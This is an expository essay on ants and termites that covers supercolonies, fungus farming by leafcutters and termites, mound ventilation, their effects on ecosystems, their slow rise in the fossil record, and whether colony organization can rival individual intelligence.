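Supercolonies aren't necessary for an invasion. *Divide and conquer* describes *Brachymyrmex patagonicus*, a South American ant that has become abundant abroad even though most of its colonies have a single queen and remain separate. Fire ants also invade without forming supercolonies. But supercolonies probably explain much of the damage that some other species do once they arrive. Individual Argentine ants fight poorly, as the battles with meat ants showed, so they rely heavily on numbers to defeat native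 ants. Their numbers can grow larger when their nests don't fight each other. *Genetic Structure, Nestmate Recognition and Behaviour of Two Cryptic Species* likewise links the success of big-headed ants to a lack of aggression between nests up to 3,000 kilometres apart.

That advantage doesn't require colonies to make better decisions than other ants. Nests thousands of kilometres apart exchange no workers, food or information, so they can't coordinate. Even among neighbouring nests, most of the benefit could come from having many queens and not killing each other's workers. Fire ants would allow a fairer test of how much colony organization matters, because the same species has both single-queen and multi-queen colonies. Comparing how the two forms spread on similar land, after similar introductions, would largely rule out venom, climate and transport as explanations for any difference.

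## How ants and termites farm fungus and reshape land

About 250 ant species in the Americas and the Macrotermitinae, a subfamily of African and Asian termites, farm fungus inside their nests. They feed it plant material and eat what grows. The fungus breaks down tough plant matter that the insects can't digest alone.

The most specialized ant farmers are the leafcutters, of the genera *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*, which feed their fungus fresh leaves. Most other farming ants use insect droppings and dead plant matter, and they tend to live in much smaller colonies. In *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants*, colonies ranged from 16 workers to 6 million across 43 species of farming ants, and the largest belonged to leafcutters. An *Atta* nest can have up to 8,000 chambers and reach 8 metres down, according to *Nest Enlargement in Leaf-Cutting Ants*.

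### From leaf to fungus garden

Garrett, Carlson and colleagues (2016), in *Leaf processing behaviour in Atta leafcutter ants*, watched a laboratory colony handle leaves for more than 70 hours. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Foragers cut disc-shaped pieces out of leaves and carry them to the nest.
2. In an underground chamber, one or more ants hold a disc steady while others lick its surface. Licking may remove wax and spread secretions that kill germs.
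3. Ants cut the disc into tiny fragments and puncture the edges with their teeth, which may help the fungus get in. Sometimes they add a drop of fluid from the abdomen.
4. An ant pushes each fragment into the garden, rocking it from side to side.
5. Ants pluck tufts of fungus from an older part of the garden and plant them on the new fragments.

The fungus later grows swellings rich in nutrients, which workers pick and feed to the larvae.

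Earlier accounts described ants chewing leaves into a pulp, but Garrett and colleagues never saw this. From leaf pieces collected at wild colonies in Colombia and Ecuador, they estimated that the ants make 2.9 kilometres of cuts to process one square metre of leaf. That is less surprising than it sounds. If the fragments were squares with sides of length $s$, and each cut made an edge for two of them, the length of cutting per square metre would be

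$$\frac{4s}{2s^2} = \frac{2}{s}$$

so 2.9 kilometres corresponds to squares about 0.7 millimetres wide. Only about 12% of the cutting happens outside the nest, so the familiar ants on the trail do just a small part of it.

Garrett and colleagues estimate that carrying and cutting up leaves takes about as much energy as the ants can get from the fungus grown on those leaves. In their laboratory, the ants preferred leaves that the researchers had already cut into smaller pieces, which would save energy.

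### Matching workers to leaves

Leafcutter workers differ greatly in size, and bigger ones usually cut tougher leaves. In *Strong positive allometry of bite force in leaf-cutter ants*, Püffel, Roces and Labonte (2023) measured the bite force of 248 *Atta vollenweideri* workers weighing between 1.5 and 47 milligrams. An ant ten times as heavy as another bites nearly eight times as hard, because larger workers have relatively larger heads and more jaw muscle. If all the ants had the same proportions, she would bite only about 4.6 times as hard.

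The team compared these forces with measurements from about 1,000 tropical plant species. A 3-milligram worker can cut the median leaf, a 5-milligram worker can cut about 70% of leaves, and the largest foragers can cut almost all of them. The smallest workers, under 1 milligram, generally don't forage.

These percentages are probably too high for working ants, because the calculation leaves out friction and assumes sharp jaws. *Biomechanics of cutting* reports that foragers' worn jaws need about twice as much force as new ones. It also estimates that a forager cuts about 3 metres of leaf in her working life, but this figure divides all of a colony's cutting among its foragers. If 12% of the cutting takes place outside the nest, each forager cuts only about 36 centimetres there.

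Some leafcutters climb a plant and drop pieces that others collect from the ground. *Evolution of self-organised division of labour driven by stigmergy in leaf-cutter ants* models how this could evolve without direct communication. Fallen leaves are the only signal in the model, so this is another case of stigmergy. But dropping leaves helps only if other ants look for them, and vice versa, so the two habits have to evolve together.

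### How much leafcutters take

One *Atta colombica* colony in Panama harvested 3,855 square metres of leaves in a year, according to Wirth, Beyschlag and colleagues (1997), in *Annual foraging of the leaf-cutting ant Atta colombica*. Its total harvest weighed 370 kilograms dry, almost a third of which was non-green material such as fruit, seeds and flower parts.

In *Herbivory rate of leaf-cutting ants in a tropical moist forest in Panama*, Herz, Beyschlag and Hölldobler (2007) measured how much foliage a whole population of *Atta* ants harvested. About 49 colonies in 100 hectares of forest took 13.2 tons a year, or 2.1% of the forest's foliage area. This is far less than the 15% of tree foliage that researchers often cite as the share *Atta* ants eat in the American tropics.

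Published estimates of how much vegetation leafcutter ants harvest range from 36 to 1,216 kilograms per hectare per year, and many are based on only one to four colonies. *Herbivory by Atta vollenweideri* (Sabattini and Bollazzi, 2023) lists these figures and reports a new one from ten colonies on Argentine rangeland: 276 kilograms, or about 7% of annual plant growth. But the researchers had picked two sites with many nests. When they checked satellite images of more than 15,000 hectares, 93.6% of the area had no nests, and only 0.2% had enough to make killing the ants worth the cost to ranchers. So leafcutters can take a lot of vegetation near their nests without taking much of it across a region.

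### Weeds, bacteria and waste

A garden of millions of identical fungus cells is vulnerable to disease. Ants remove foreign fungi and, according to many articles, also carry bacteria that make antibiotics against *Escovopsis*, a fungus that attacks the crop. Ted Schultz, an ant researcher at the Smithsonian, told Golembiewski (2024) that human farmers might learn from how ants avoid antibiotic resistance.

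Some leafcutter ants use antibiotic-producing bacteria that live on their bodies, but others don't. Innocent, Sapountzis and colleagues (2024), in *From the inside out*, sampled the chests of ants from 62 wild colonies of 11 species in Panama. The best-studied antibiotic producer, *Pseudonocardia*, was abundant in only three species, two of them *Acromyrmex* leafcutters. The leafcutter *Atta colombica* had none and relies on cleaning and on secretions from its own glands. Laboratory colonies often pick up bacteria that the same species doesn't carry in the wild, which has misled earlier studies.

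The threat may also be smaller than biologists thought. *The fungus Escovopsis*, a 2025 review by Elliot, Montoya and colleagues, concludes that this fungus does little harm to whole colonies and may only exploit gardens that are already weakened. Almost nobody has studied how it spreads between wild nests.

Gardens contain many other microbes. *Novel killer yeasts and toxins from the gardens of fungus-growing ants* (2026) describes 180 yeast strains of 59 species isolated from 28 Brazilian nests. Some make toxins against other fungi and might protect the crop, but finding them in the gardens doesn't show that they do.

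Leafcutters also produce a lot of waste, mostly spent garden material. The colonies that Herz and colleagues studied threw out 9.4 tons a year, about 70% of the weight they brought in. In *Atta colombica*, some workers carry waste to a heap outside, and a few others stay there and turn it over.

Handling waste is dangerous for leaf-cutting ants. In *Mortality rates and division of labor in the leaf-cutting ant, Atta colombica* (2006), Brown, Bot and Hart put 360 waste carriers in dishes with or without waste. Those with their own colony's waste died at a rate 58% higher than those without any. Germs may have caused the extra deaths, but the ants with waste were also busy sorting it while the others mostly sat still, so exertion could explain part of the difference. Only 0.2% of the ants working outside are heap workers, so the colony loses few ants this way.

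Leafcutter ants don't always keep waste workers apart from the rest of the colony, though doing so should protect the fungus garden. In laboratory groups of *Acromyrmex ambiguus*, about 35% of marked foragers turned up in the waste chamber, according to *Avoidance of plants unsuitable for the symbiotic fungus in leaf-cutting ants*. On these visits, foragers can learn which plants have harmed the fungus and then stop collecting them.

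### How termites farm

Fungus-growing termites prepare food for their fungus in their guts. Colonies of the genus *Macrotermes* can have millions of workers and soldiers, and they feed on dead wood, dry grass and leaf litter.

Old workers collect the plant matter and carry it to the nest. Young workers eat it with nodules, small growths on the fungus that contain its spores. They only partly digest the mixture and deposit it as fresh faeces on the fungus comb, a spongy structure there. The spores germinate on the comb, and within 15 to 20 days the fungus matures and produces new nodules, according to *The Termite Fungal Cultivar Termitomyces Combines Diverse Enzymes and Oxidative Reactions*.

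The fungus, *Termitomyces*, breaks down the woody material. *Caste-specific nutritional differences define carbon and nitrogen fluxes within symbiotic food webs* compares the comb to an external rumen, the stomach chamber where microbes digest a cow's grass. The nodules are 7 to 9% nitrogen, a nutrient scarce in dead plants, and mainly feed the larvae and the queen (*You eat what you find*). Most workers and soldiers eat old comb.

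Termite farms also have a weed, a fungus called *Xylaria* that can lie dormant and take over the comb if the termites stop tending it. *Termite sanitary behaviour and their associated bacteria protect against latent Xylaria* (2026) reports that the termites' cleaning and the bacteria that live with them both help hold *Xylaria* back, and also protect the termites from a fungus that infects them.

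| | Leafcutter ants | Fungus-growing termites |
|---|---|---|
| Food for the fungus | Mostly fresh leaves | Dead wood, grass and litter |
| Preparation | Ants cut it into fragments | Young workers eat it and deposit it as faeces |
| Spent garden | Workers throw it away | Workers and soldiers eat it |
| Crop for a new colony | The queen brings it from her old nest | In most species, the first workers collect spores outside |

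When a young leafcutter queen leaves her mother's colony, she carries a bit of its fungus in her mouth and uses it to start her own garden. Some of her microbes probably come from that colony too. *Bacterial communities of fungus-growing ant queens are species-specific and suggest vertical transmission* (2025) found that queens of different species carry different bacteria, as would be expected if colonies pass them on to their daughter queens.

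Most fungus-farming termite kings and queens start a colony with no crop, so their first workers have to find spores from mushrooms that sprout from established nests. Exceptions include the genus *Microtermes*, in which the queen carries spores in her gut, and *Macrotermes bellicosus*, in which the king does. The ants' method gives a new colony a strain that has already fed another colony. A termite colony that has to find spores could fail if it finds none, but it can also pick up new combinations of fungal genes.

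### When farming began

Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues compared DNA to build family trees of 276 ant species and 475 fungi and estimate when the branches split (*The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*, 2024). Both trees suggest that ant farming began about 66 million years ago, around the time an asteroid impact wiped out most of the dinosaurs.

Dust and soot from the impact blocked sunlight, so plants died and fungi that live on dead matter flourished. Ants that already ate some fungus would have had an advantage. Jonathan Shik, an entomologist who wasn't involved in the study, told Smithsonian magazine that the study's case is solid (*Ants Farmed Fungi in the Wake of Dinosaurs' Demise*).

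The timing fits, but DNA dating isn't precise enough to tie the start of farming to one disaster. The team's central estimate, 66.65 million years ago, is slightly before the impact. Innocent and colleagues put the start of farming at 55 to 60 million years ago, well after the impact. Fossils don't help much, because the oldest known ant fungus chambers are at most 10 million years old.

Termite farming is about half as old as ant farming. DNA studies put its origin at 24 to 34 million years ago, and *Fungiculture or Termite Husbandry?* places it in African rainforest about 31 million years ago. It evolved only once, and neither the termites nor their fungi went back to living apart. Termite farming also has better fossil evidence than ant farming. *Oligocene Termite Nests with In Situ Fungus Gardens* describes nests from Tanzania that are at least 23 million years old and still contain their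 fungus combs.

### Farming without farmers who plan

People have farmed for about 12,000 years, and ants have farmed for more than 5,000 times as long. Early farming ants kept small, slow-growing gardens of fungi that could also live in the wild. According to Schultz and colleagues, ants fully domesticated a crop only about 27 million years ago, when parts of South America became drier. The drier climate probably cut off some ants' fungus from its wild relatives, which needed wet forest. Leafcutting began about 8 to 12 million years ago.

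Natural selection changed the ants and their fungus together. *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* reports that the ants lost the ability to make arginine, an amino acid that the fungus supplies, and probably couldn't give up farming after that. The leafcutters' fungus lost part of an enzyme that breaks down lignin, the substance that makes wood hard. It hardly needs that enzyme when ants bring it fresh leaves. *Evidence of cellular adaptations in a fungal cultivar promoting resource exchange* (2025) argues that the fungus also evolved features in its cells for feeding the ants.

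Much of a leafcutter colony's farming skill comes from inherited behaviour and the biology of the fungus, rather than from what the ants work out for themselves. Ants can learn to avoid a harmful plant within days, but nobody has seen a colony invent a new way of preparing leaves, whereas a human farmer can try a new method and teach it to a neighbour within a year.

### Building and ventilating a mound

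Termite mounds can be thousands of times as tall as the insects are long, yet no termite knows the design. Workers build by stigmergy, adding soil where others have just put some down. Ants can enlarge a nest in a similar way. *Nest Enlargement in Leaf-Cutting Ants* found that moving brood and fungus into a place makes workers dig a chamber there, so a colony gets more chambers as its garden grows, without any ant measuring the garden.

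A large colony's mound needs ventilation because the termites and their fungus use up oxygen and give off carbon dioxide. Gas takes about four days to spread 2 metres through still air, but air moving at 1 centimetre a second covers that distance in a little over three minutes. Biologists long disagreed about whether wind, the colony's own heat or outside temperature moved the air.

King, Ocko and Mahadevan (2015), in *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation*, measured the airflow directly. They studied 25 mounds of *Odontotermes obesus* near Bangalore, India. Each mound had a large central chimney and thin outer ridges containing air channels. The walls are full of tiny pores that let gases seep through but block most wind.

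The sensor had three small glass beads in a row. A pulse of current warmed the middle bead, and the researchers measured the air's speed and direction from how much heat reached the beads on either side. They had to work within about five minutes, because termites attack foreign objects and plaster them with building material.

By day the thin ridges warm faster than the chimney, so air rises in the ridges and sinks in the chimney. At night the ridges cool faster, and the flow reverses and is stronger. In the one nest where the team tracked carbon dioxide, it built up to nearly 6% during the day, about 140 times the level in outside air, and stayed fairly low at night, so the mound doesn't keep conditions constant.

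Blowing a powerful fan at a mound didn't change the airflow inside, which is evidence against wind as the cause. An abandoned mound had the same daily cycle as the live ones, so the colony's heat can't be the main cause. But the team had only one abandoned mound, and its airflow at night was much weaker, so I wouldn't rule out some contribution from the colony.

Other mounds may work differently. *Macrotermes bellicosus* builds closed mounds in part of West Africa but mounds with openings near the base in Uganda, according to *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel*.

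Temperature inside a termite mound is steadier than the carbon dioxide level. *Termite mound architecture and climate control* (2025), a review of 70 years of research, reports that nest temperatures vary by no more than 4°C, and that they are as stable in empty mounds as in occupied ones. Bigger mounds have steadier temperatures than smaller ones of the same shape because they warm and cool more slowly. Termites therefore don't have to keep adjusting the temperature once the mound exists, although they do have to keep repairing the mound. How their building behaviour produces a shape that works so well is still mostly unknown.

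### Effects on soil, crops and forests

Ecologists call ants and termites ecosystem engineers because they change the physical environment in ways that affect many other species. The largest known example is in the dry forest of northeastern Brazil. *A vast 4,000-year-old spatial pattern of termite mounds* (Martin, Funch and colleagues, 2018) estimates that about 200 million mounds cover an area the size of Great Britain. Each mound is about 2.5 metres high and 9 metres across, and together they contain about 10 cubic kilometres of soil.

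These mounds are heaps of soil that termites dumped while digging tunnels, and they have no ventilation system. The 11 mounds that the team dated were 690 to 3,820 years old. The mounds are evenly spaced, but termites from neighbouring mounds showed little aggression when the researchers put them together, so rivalry between colonies may not explain the spacing.

Some mounds in South Africa are much older. Francis and colleagues (2024), in *Calcareous termite mounds in South Africa are ancient carbon reservoirs*, used radiocarbon to date mounds in Namaqualand, a dry region near the west coast. Organic material inside was 13,000 to 19,000 years old, and some carbonate minerals were up to 34,000 years old. Termites still live in the mounds, though not necessarily the original colonies. They carry plant material deep into the soil, which helps store carbon that would otherwise soon return to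 the air.

In African savannas, fungus-growing termites also account for up to 20% of the carbon that returns from dead plants to the air, according to *Fungiculture or Termite Husbandry?*. The highest estimate, however, is 90%, from a very dry site.

Ants and termites can also help crops. Evans, Dawes and colleagues (2011), in *Ants and termites increase crop yield in a dry climate*, compared wheat plots in Western Australia with and without insecticide. Plots that kept their ants and termites yielded 36% more wheat. More rain soaked in through the insects' tunnels, and the soil had more nitrogen. The result may not apply to wetter farmland, where earthworms do much of the same digging. Because earthworms dig without forming colonies, loosening soil is poor evidence for the power of coordination.

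Termites can reduce the effects of drought in rainforest. For *Termites mitigate the effects of drought in tropical rainforest* (2019), Ashton, Griffiths and colleagues used poison to reduce termite numbers in some plots in Borneo before the severe drought of 2015 and 2016. In the untreated plots, termite numbers more than doubled during the drought. Leaf litter decayed faster there than in the treated plots, the soil was about a third moister, and about 50% more seedlings survived. The two sets of plots were much more alike in wetter conditions, so a study that ended before the drought would have missed most of these effects.

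Warmth has a strong effect on how fast termites eat wood. Zanne, Flores-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *Termite sensitivity to temperature affects global wood decay rates*, put out blocks of pine at 133 sites on six continents. Decay by termites was more than 6.8 times as fast for every 10°C increase in temperature, a much steeper rise than for decay by microbes. At that rate, 2°C of warming would speed it up by

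$$6.8^{0.2} \approx 1.47$$

or about 47%. But the figure comes mostly from comparing warm places with cool ones, and it partly reflects how much likelier termites are to find wood in the tropics. A forest that warms by 2°C won't see that increase unless termites already live there or can move in, and they also need enough dead wood to eat.

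## How long the rise of ants and termites took and where it stopped

Ants and termites lived in colonies for tens of millions of years before they became common. Both existed in the Cretaceous (about 145 to 66 million years ago), but ants then made up at most 1.5% of the insects in any fossil deposit. In amber from about 20 million years ago, ants make up roughly a third of the insects.

### The oldest ants and termites

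The oldest known ant lived about 113 million years ago in what is now northeastern Brazil. Its fossil sat unnoticed for years in a museum's limestone collection, according to Myrmecological News Blog's *‘Hell Ant’ fossil unearthed in museum collection becomes the oldest known ant*. Researchers described it in 2025 as a new species, *Vulcanidris cratensis*. It belonged to the hell ants, an extinct group with scythe-like jaws that moved upwards. Ferrari (2025), in *Researchers find oldest ant known to science*, reports that it was about half an inch long and 13 million years older than any previously known ant fossil.

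Jaws that specialized must have taken time to evolve, so the first ants were probably much older. Biologists estimate their age by counting the genetic differences between living species and using fossils of known age to work out how fast such differences build up. In *Adaptive radiation and social evolution of the ants*, Vizueta, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared 163 ant genomes and estimated that ants originated more than 150 million years ago, at least 37 million years before the Brazilian fossil.

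Earlier estimates put the last common ancestor of living ants at 115 to 170 million years ago. Barden (2017), in *Fossil ants*, notes that the oldest of these estimates predate every known fossil of the larger group that includes ants, bees and stinging wasps. But the fossil record has large gaps. Most deposits with ants are in the Northern Hemisphere, and three living subfamilies have no known fossils.

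Termites are probably a little older than ants. The wings of *Valditermes brenanae*, from English rocks about 130 million years old, are among the oldest termite fossils, according to *Termite colonies from mid-Cretaceous Myanmar demonstrate their early eusocial lifestyle*. Robin, D’Haese and Barden (2019), in *Fossil amber reveals springtails’ longstanding dispersal by social insects*, trace the record back further, to Russian deposits from the start of the Cretaceous. Estimates from DNA are again earlier. *Phylogeny of Dictyoptera* estimates that the termite lineage began about 195 million years ago and that living termites share an ancestor from about 150 million years ago. Other animals could have made the structures in rocks about 215 million years old that some researchers had identified as termite nests.

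Ants and termites both had complex societies long before they were common. Barden lists four early ant genera with both queens and workers. One piece of amber holds up to 11 workers of the same species, and because ants were so rare then, these workers were probably foraging together. *Sensory evidence for complex communication and advanced sociality in early ants* reaches a similar conclusion from ants in amber about 100 million years old. Termites from the same period had several castes.

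### Counting ants in amber and rock

Palaeontologists track the rise of ants by measuring what fraction of the insects in a deposit are ants. The figure for Early Eocene amber below comes from *The rise of the ants revealed in amber*, and the others come from Barden.

| Deposit | Age in millions of years | Material | Ants as a share of insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cretaceous deposits | 100–78 | Amber and rock | 1.5% at most |
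| Early Eocene amber | About 50–55 | Amber | Up to 10% |
| Messel, Germany | 47 | Rock | 13.1% |
| Florissant, United States | 34 | Rock | 20% |
| Dominican Republic | About 20 | Amber | 27–36% |

Termites rose later and less steeply. They make up as much as 6% of the insects in Dominican amber, according to Robin and colleagues. The family Termitidae now includes more than three-quarters of termite species. Its oldest known member comes from Early Eocene amber in India, but *The termites of Early Eocene Cambay amber* suggests that the family stayed rare until some time after the Early Oligocene, which began about 34 million years ago. Termites began farming fungus at roughly that time.

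A deposit contains only insects that died in a particular lake or got stuck to a particular tree, so these shares don't directly measure the makeup of the whole insect population. About half of the Messel ants were winged queens and males of giant species whose workers nobody has found. They may have fallen into the lake during mating flights. Excluding these winged ants lowers the ants' share of the Messel insects from 13% to about 7%.

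Tree resin also traps some insects more readily than others. Researchers in Mexico compared the insects in amber with the catches of modern traps, and the best match was a mixture of catches in which sticky traps accounted for 79% (*Entrapment Bias of Arthropods in Miocene Amber Revealed by Trapping Experiments*). Resin mainly catches small flying insects, so worker ants should be underrepresented in amber. But ants often walk up trunks, and *Necrophagy by insects in Oculudentavis and other lizard body fossils* describes ants that walked across sticky traps to reach dead lizards and were more likely than flies to get caught.

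The number of animals that resin catches depends heavily on the type of tree. Most Cretaceous amber came from conifers, while Dominican amber came from *Hymenaea*, a tropical tree in the bean family. *Agathis vs. Hymenaea* (Solórzano-Kraemer, Monleón-Getino and colleagues, 2025) compared recent resin from living trees. It reported 48 insects and other arthropods in 2.6 kilograms of resin from *Agathis* conifers in New Caledonia and nearly 4,000 in 2.3 kilograms from *Hymenaea* in Madagascar, about 90 times as many per kilogram. The conifer resin probably catches fewer because it hardens faster.

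The rise of ants could still be real. Resin that catches few animals lowers the ants' share only if it misses ants more often than other insects. The *Agathis* resin held mostly mites, springtails and other wingless animals, including ants, so conifer resin might even exaggerate how common ants were, though a sample of 48 is too small to settle that. The rise also appears in rock deposits, which contain no resin.

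A few very common species account for much of the increase. In a collection of 11,678 ants from Baltic amber, about 44 million years old, 46% belonged to *Ctenobethylus goepperti*. In Dominican amber, *Azteca alpha* makes up 30 to 50% of all the ants. Even without *Azteca alpha*, ants make up 16 to 28% of the remaining insects in Dominican amber, at least ten times their Cretaceous share.

### Why the rise took so long

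Song and Xi (2026), in *Insights into Ant Phylogeny from Mitogenomic Sampling Across All Extant Subfamilies*, say that ants had only a modest effect on ecosystems for their first 60 to 80 million years. If ants arose 150 million years ago and became common about 50 million years ago, the delay was closer to 100 million years.

Flowering plants may have helped ants diversify by giving them new places to live and new food. *Macroecological diversification of ants is linked to angiosperm evolution* argues that tree-nesting ants diversified as flowering plants created warmer, wetter and more complex forests. Ants also diversified outside forests around the time flowering plants evolved forms of photosynthesis suited to open land.

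The dates for the rise of ants and the spread of flowering plants don't match perfectly. Flowering plants diversified fastest between about 115 and 90 million years ago, according to *Evolution of Insect Pollination Before Angiosperms and Lessons for Modern Ecosystems*, and ants were still rare 12 million years after that. But a group of plants can have many species without covering much land. *Diversification and extinction of Hemiptera in deep time* dates the dominance of flowering plants on land to the last 50 million years, which matches the rise of ants much better.

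Honeydew is a likely link between the plants and the ants, because it gives a colony plant sugar without the need to digest leaves. The Hemiptera study found that flowering plants reduced extinction in the order that includes aphids and scale insects, so the supply of honeydew may have grown. This evidence is indirect. Wheeler thought *Ctenobethylus goepperti* tended plant-lice in the Baltic forests, but he judged mainly by what similar ants do today.

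Ant genomes suggest that some of the biology for new diets evolved early. *Adaptive radiation and social evolution of the ants* reports that gene families involved in digestion, hormones, chemical senses and the scented wax on ants' bodies expanded in the common ancestor of ants. These changes may have been necessary for the later rise, but they came far too early to have triggered it.

Another possible cause is the loss of the early lineages. Most Cretaceous ants belonged to branches that left no living descendants, such as the hell ants. The last known fossils of these branches are about 78 million years old, and all the well-preserved ants from 55 million years ago onward belong to the modern group. The asteroid struck during this gap, so nobody knows whether it killed the early lineages or they were already gone. *Tiny fossils reveal big insights about ant ancestors* (Pujari, 2026) describes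 two ants from Saskatchewan that may help answer this, since ant fossils from between 72 and 56 million years ago are rare.

Even if early ants competed with modern ants, their disappearance can't explain much of the increase. The two groups together made up no more than 1.5% of Cretaceous insects, so modern ants would still have been rare even if they had taken over every place the early ants had held.

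Growth in colony size fits the evidence better. A small colony can put only a few workers on a tree trunk, while a large one can keep a column of them there all day. The common ants in amber include species of *Lasius*, *Formica* and *Azteca*, and many living species of these genera have large colonies. Amber preserves ants one by one or in small groups, so nobody can count the workers in an extinct colony.

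Vizueta and colleagues also found that natural selection had altered many caste-related genes in the ancestor of the formicoids, the branch that includes most of today's common ants. A formicoid ant preserved in New Jersey amber is 92 million years old, so these changes happened tens of millions of years before the rise. Like the digestive genes, these changes may have made large colonies possible without immediately leading to them.

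The genome study explains the number of ant species better than the number of ants. Lineages have more species when their chromosomes break and rejoin more often, and BGI, a Chinese genomics organization, says this pattern holds across ten subfamilies. *Transposable elements as evolutionary catalysts of ant macrodiversity* (2026) proposes that pieces of DNA that move around the genome are partly responsible. But as with the thin-armoured ants, a lineage that gains species quickly doesn't necessarily become common.

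The most plausible explanation is that ants had the social behaviour early but could not form large colonies until there were forests that could feed them. This explains both the long delay and the dominance of a few species. Direct evidence of the size of early colonies would be the best test.

### Where ants and termites don't live

After more than 100 million years, no ants or termites live in the open sea, and none are native to Antarctica. Only a few ant species, and no termites, live in the far north. Hawaii had no ants until people brought them.

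Cold is the main barrier on land. An ant's small body loses heat too quickly to stay much warmer than its surroundings. Larvae need warmth to grow, and a northern summer may be too short to raise them. The colony also has to survive every winter without migrating, and frozen ground limits how deep it can dig. Ants that live in cold places often nest under stones that warm up in the sun.

Even large ants are limited by cold. The largest extinct ants were more than 6 centimetres long and lived only where the average annual temperature was above 20°C. Barden notes that the largest living ants seem to have the same limit. Ranges have also shrunk as the climate cooled. Weaver ants now live in the tropics of Africa, Asia and Australia, but their fossils occur across Europe, some only 7 million years old.

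Termites face an extra problem on the tundra, which has hardly any wood for them to eat. Cold also slows both the termites and the microbes that help them digest wood. Based on the temperature sensitivity that Zanne and colleagues measured, termites in a place 15°C cooler would break down wood about one-eighteenth as fast.

Antarctica was warm enough for forests during much of the time that ants have existed, so ants could have lived there and died out when it froze. Springtails, which do not form colonies, have spread more widely than ants and live on every continent, including Antarctica. Some can disperse by water, and others have travelled on social insects. Robin and colleagues describe a piece of Dominican amber, about 16 million years old, in which 25 springtails of one species cling to or lie close to a winged termite and a winged ant.

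The sea is difficult for nearly all insects because they breathe air through openings in their bodies. Ants and termites also need a dry or air-filled nest for their young. A few ant species nest in mangrove mud and survive high tide in pockets of trapped air, but they look for food at low tide.

Solitary insects have also survived almost everywhere that ants and termites live. A colony needs enough food nearby to last for years, whereas a solitary insect can grow up on one seed, one carcass or in a puddle that dries out within weeks. Some solitary insects have defences against ants. In the Cretaceous, nearly all green lacewings belonged to a subfamily that later died out, possibly because ants killed its larvae while the larvae were hunting honeydew-producing insects. The larvae of the three living subfamilies have structures that protect them from ants. Other insects came to live with ants.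 Barden mentions a group of more than 350 beetle species that all depend on ant colonies and have a fossil record going back to the Early Eocene.

### Compared with human expansion

More than 60 million years passed between the Brazilian hell ant and the time when ants made up a tenth of the insects in amber. That is over 200 times as long as our own species has existed, which is about 300,000 years. Within that shorter time, people had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, the Americas by at least 15,000 years ago and New Zealand about 750 years ago.

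The gap is even wider in generations. If a colony takes five years to produce new colonies, 60 million years is 12 million generations. People have had about 11,000, at 27 years each. In years, the human rise was still about nine times as fast if we count from when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, six or seven million years ago. Counting from then includes the evolution of large brains and skilled hands, which human expansion also depended on.

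The main reason is that people can change how they live without changing their genes. A useful gene spreads only through descendants. Suppose a new gene gives colonies 1% more offspring colonies than their rivals, and one colony in a million has it. The ratio of colonies with the gene to colonies without it then grows by 1% per generation. For that ratio to go from one in a million to a million to one takes

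$$\frac{\ln(10^{12})}{\ln(1.01)} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ generations}$$

or about 14,000 years at five years per generation. People reached nearly every habitable part of the Americas in about that time. They went from the Arctic to the tropics mostly by changing their clothes, shelters, tools and food, though genes for things like coping with thin mountain air spread as well.

But 14,000 years is far shorter than the ants' delay, so the slow spread of any one gene can't explain it. The ants must have needed many changes that built on one another, or suitable plants and climates, or both.

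Ants can spread quickly when distance is the only obstacle. Argentine ants reached six continents in about 150 years, though only with human help. Culture lets people copy a skill from strangers. Chinese farmers were growing maize, an American crop, within a century of Columbus's first voyage. Other ants have lived alongside fungus-farming ants for tens of millions of years without learning to farm.

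## Whether insect dominance shows that coordination can rival intelligence

People sometimes argue from the success of ants and termites to a general claim about intelligence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ants and termites are dominant.
2. A single ant or termite is a simple animal.
3. Colonies are dominant because of how their members are organized.
4. Therefore, organization can substitute for individual intelligence.

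The argument works best if "dominant" means having a large share of biomass or excluding competitors. It works badly if the word means being numerous or widespread, because some animals without colonies do better. It also works badly if the word means controlling other species, because humans do this far more than ants. Premise 2 is doubtful under any of these meanings, because single ants are fairly capable.

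### Wilson's case

E. O. Wilson made the best-known case for a link between social life and dominance in *The Social Conquest of Earth*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson's New Take on Human Nature*, he argued that ants dominate their small habitats and humans the "macroworld" because both cooperate unusually closely. Wilson counted humans as eusocial under a looser definition than the usual one, which required only that several generations live together, divide the work and give up some of their own interests for the group. He thought every eusocial species had started with a nest to defend, which for early humans was a campsite.

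In an interview with Zimmer (2012), Wilson said that the most advanced social insects make up only about 3% of known animal species but at least 50% of the biomass in most land habitats. Such claims rested on few measurements. *The Ants*, which he and Hölldobler published in 1990, cites data from Amazonian rainforest, where ants and termites made up about a third of all animal biomass. With bees and wasps, they made up more than 75% of insect biomass. Hölldobler and Wilson acknowledged that nobody had made comparable measurements elsewhere and called their wider claim a "subjective impression".

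In the more recent global totals, ants and termites make up roughly 40% of land arthropod biomass, still far more than their share of species.

Wilson told High Profiles that groups can win by fighting, but also by using their environment more thoroughly and building up a bigger population. Colonies could plausibly gain biomass this second way without having to outwit anything.

A mathematical model supports premise 3. *Eusociality outcompetes egalitarian and solitary strategies when resources are limited* compares solitary animals, egalitarian groups (in which every member breeds) and eusocial groups (in which only some do). Eusocial groups generally increased the number of animals an environment can support by more than egalitarian groups did, and they outcompeted the others in most settings. The model is very simple, and it compares ways of dividing reproduction without accounting for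 the animals' intelligence.

### Comparison with animals that live alone

Solitary insects are a better test of premise 3 than humans because their brains closely resemble those of ants. If ants do better than solitary insects, brains probably aren't the reason. The table also includes some other small animals that don't live in colonies.

| Meaning of dominance | Ants and termites | Animals without colonies |
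|---|---|---|
| Number | About 20 quadrillion ants | Mites outnumber ants in the soil by more than 100 to 1 |
| Biomass | About 40% of land arthropod biomass | At most 60%, from far more species |
| Range | Every continent except Antarctica | Springtails live on all seven continents |
| Excluding competitors | Argentine ants displace most native ants | Red crabs keep giant snails out of Christmas Island's forest |
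| Control over other species | Amazon ants raise other ants to work for them | The jewel wasp stings a cockroach and leads it to her burrow |

Only the biomass row clearly favours colonies. Argentine ants mostly displace other ants, which also live in colonies, so their success doesn't show that colonies beat solitary animals. The yellow crazy ants that wipe out Christmas Island's red crabs are better evidence, because the crabs don't live in colonies and are many times the ants' size.

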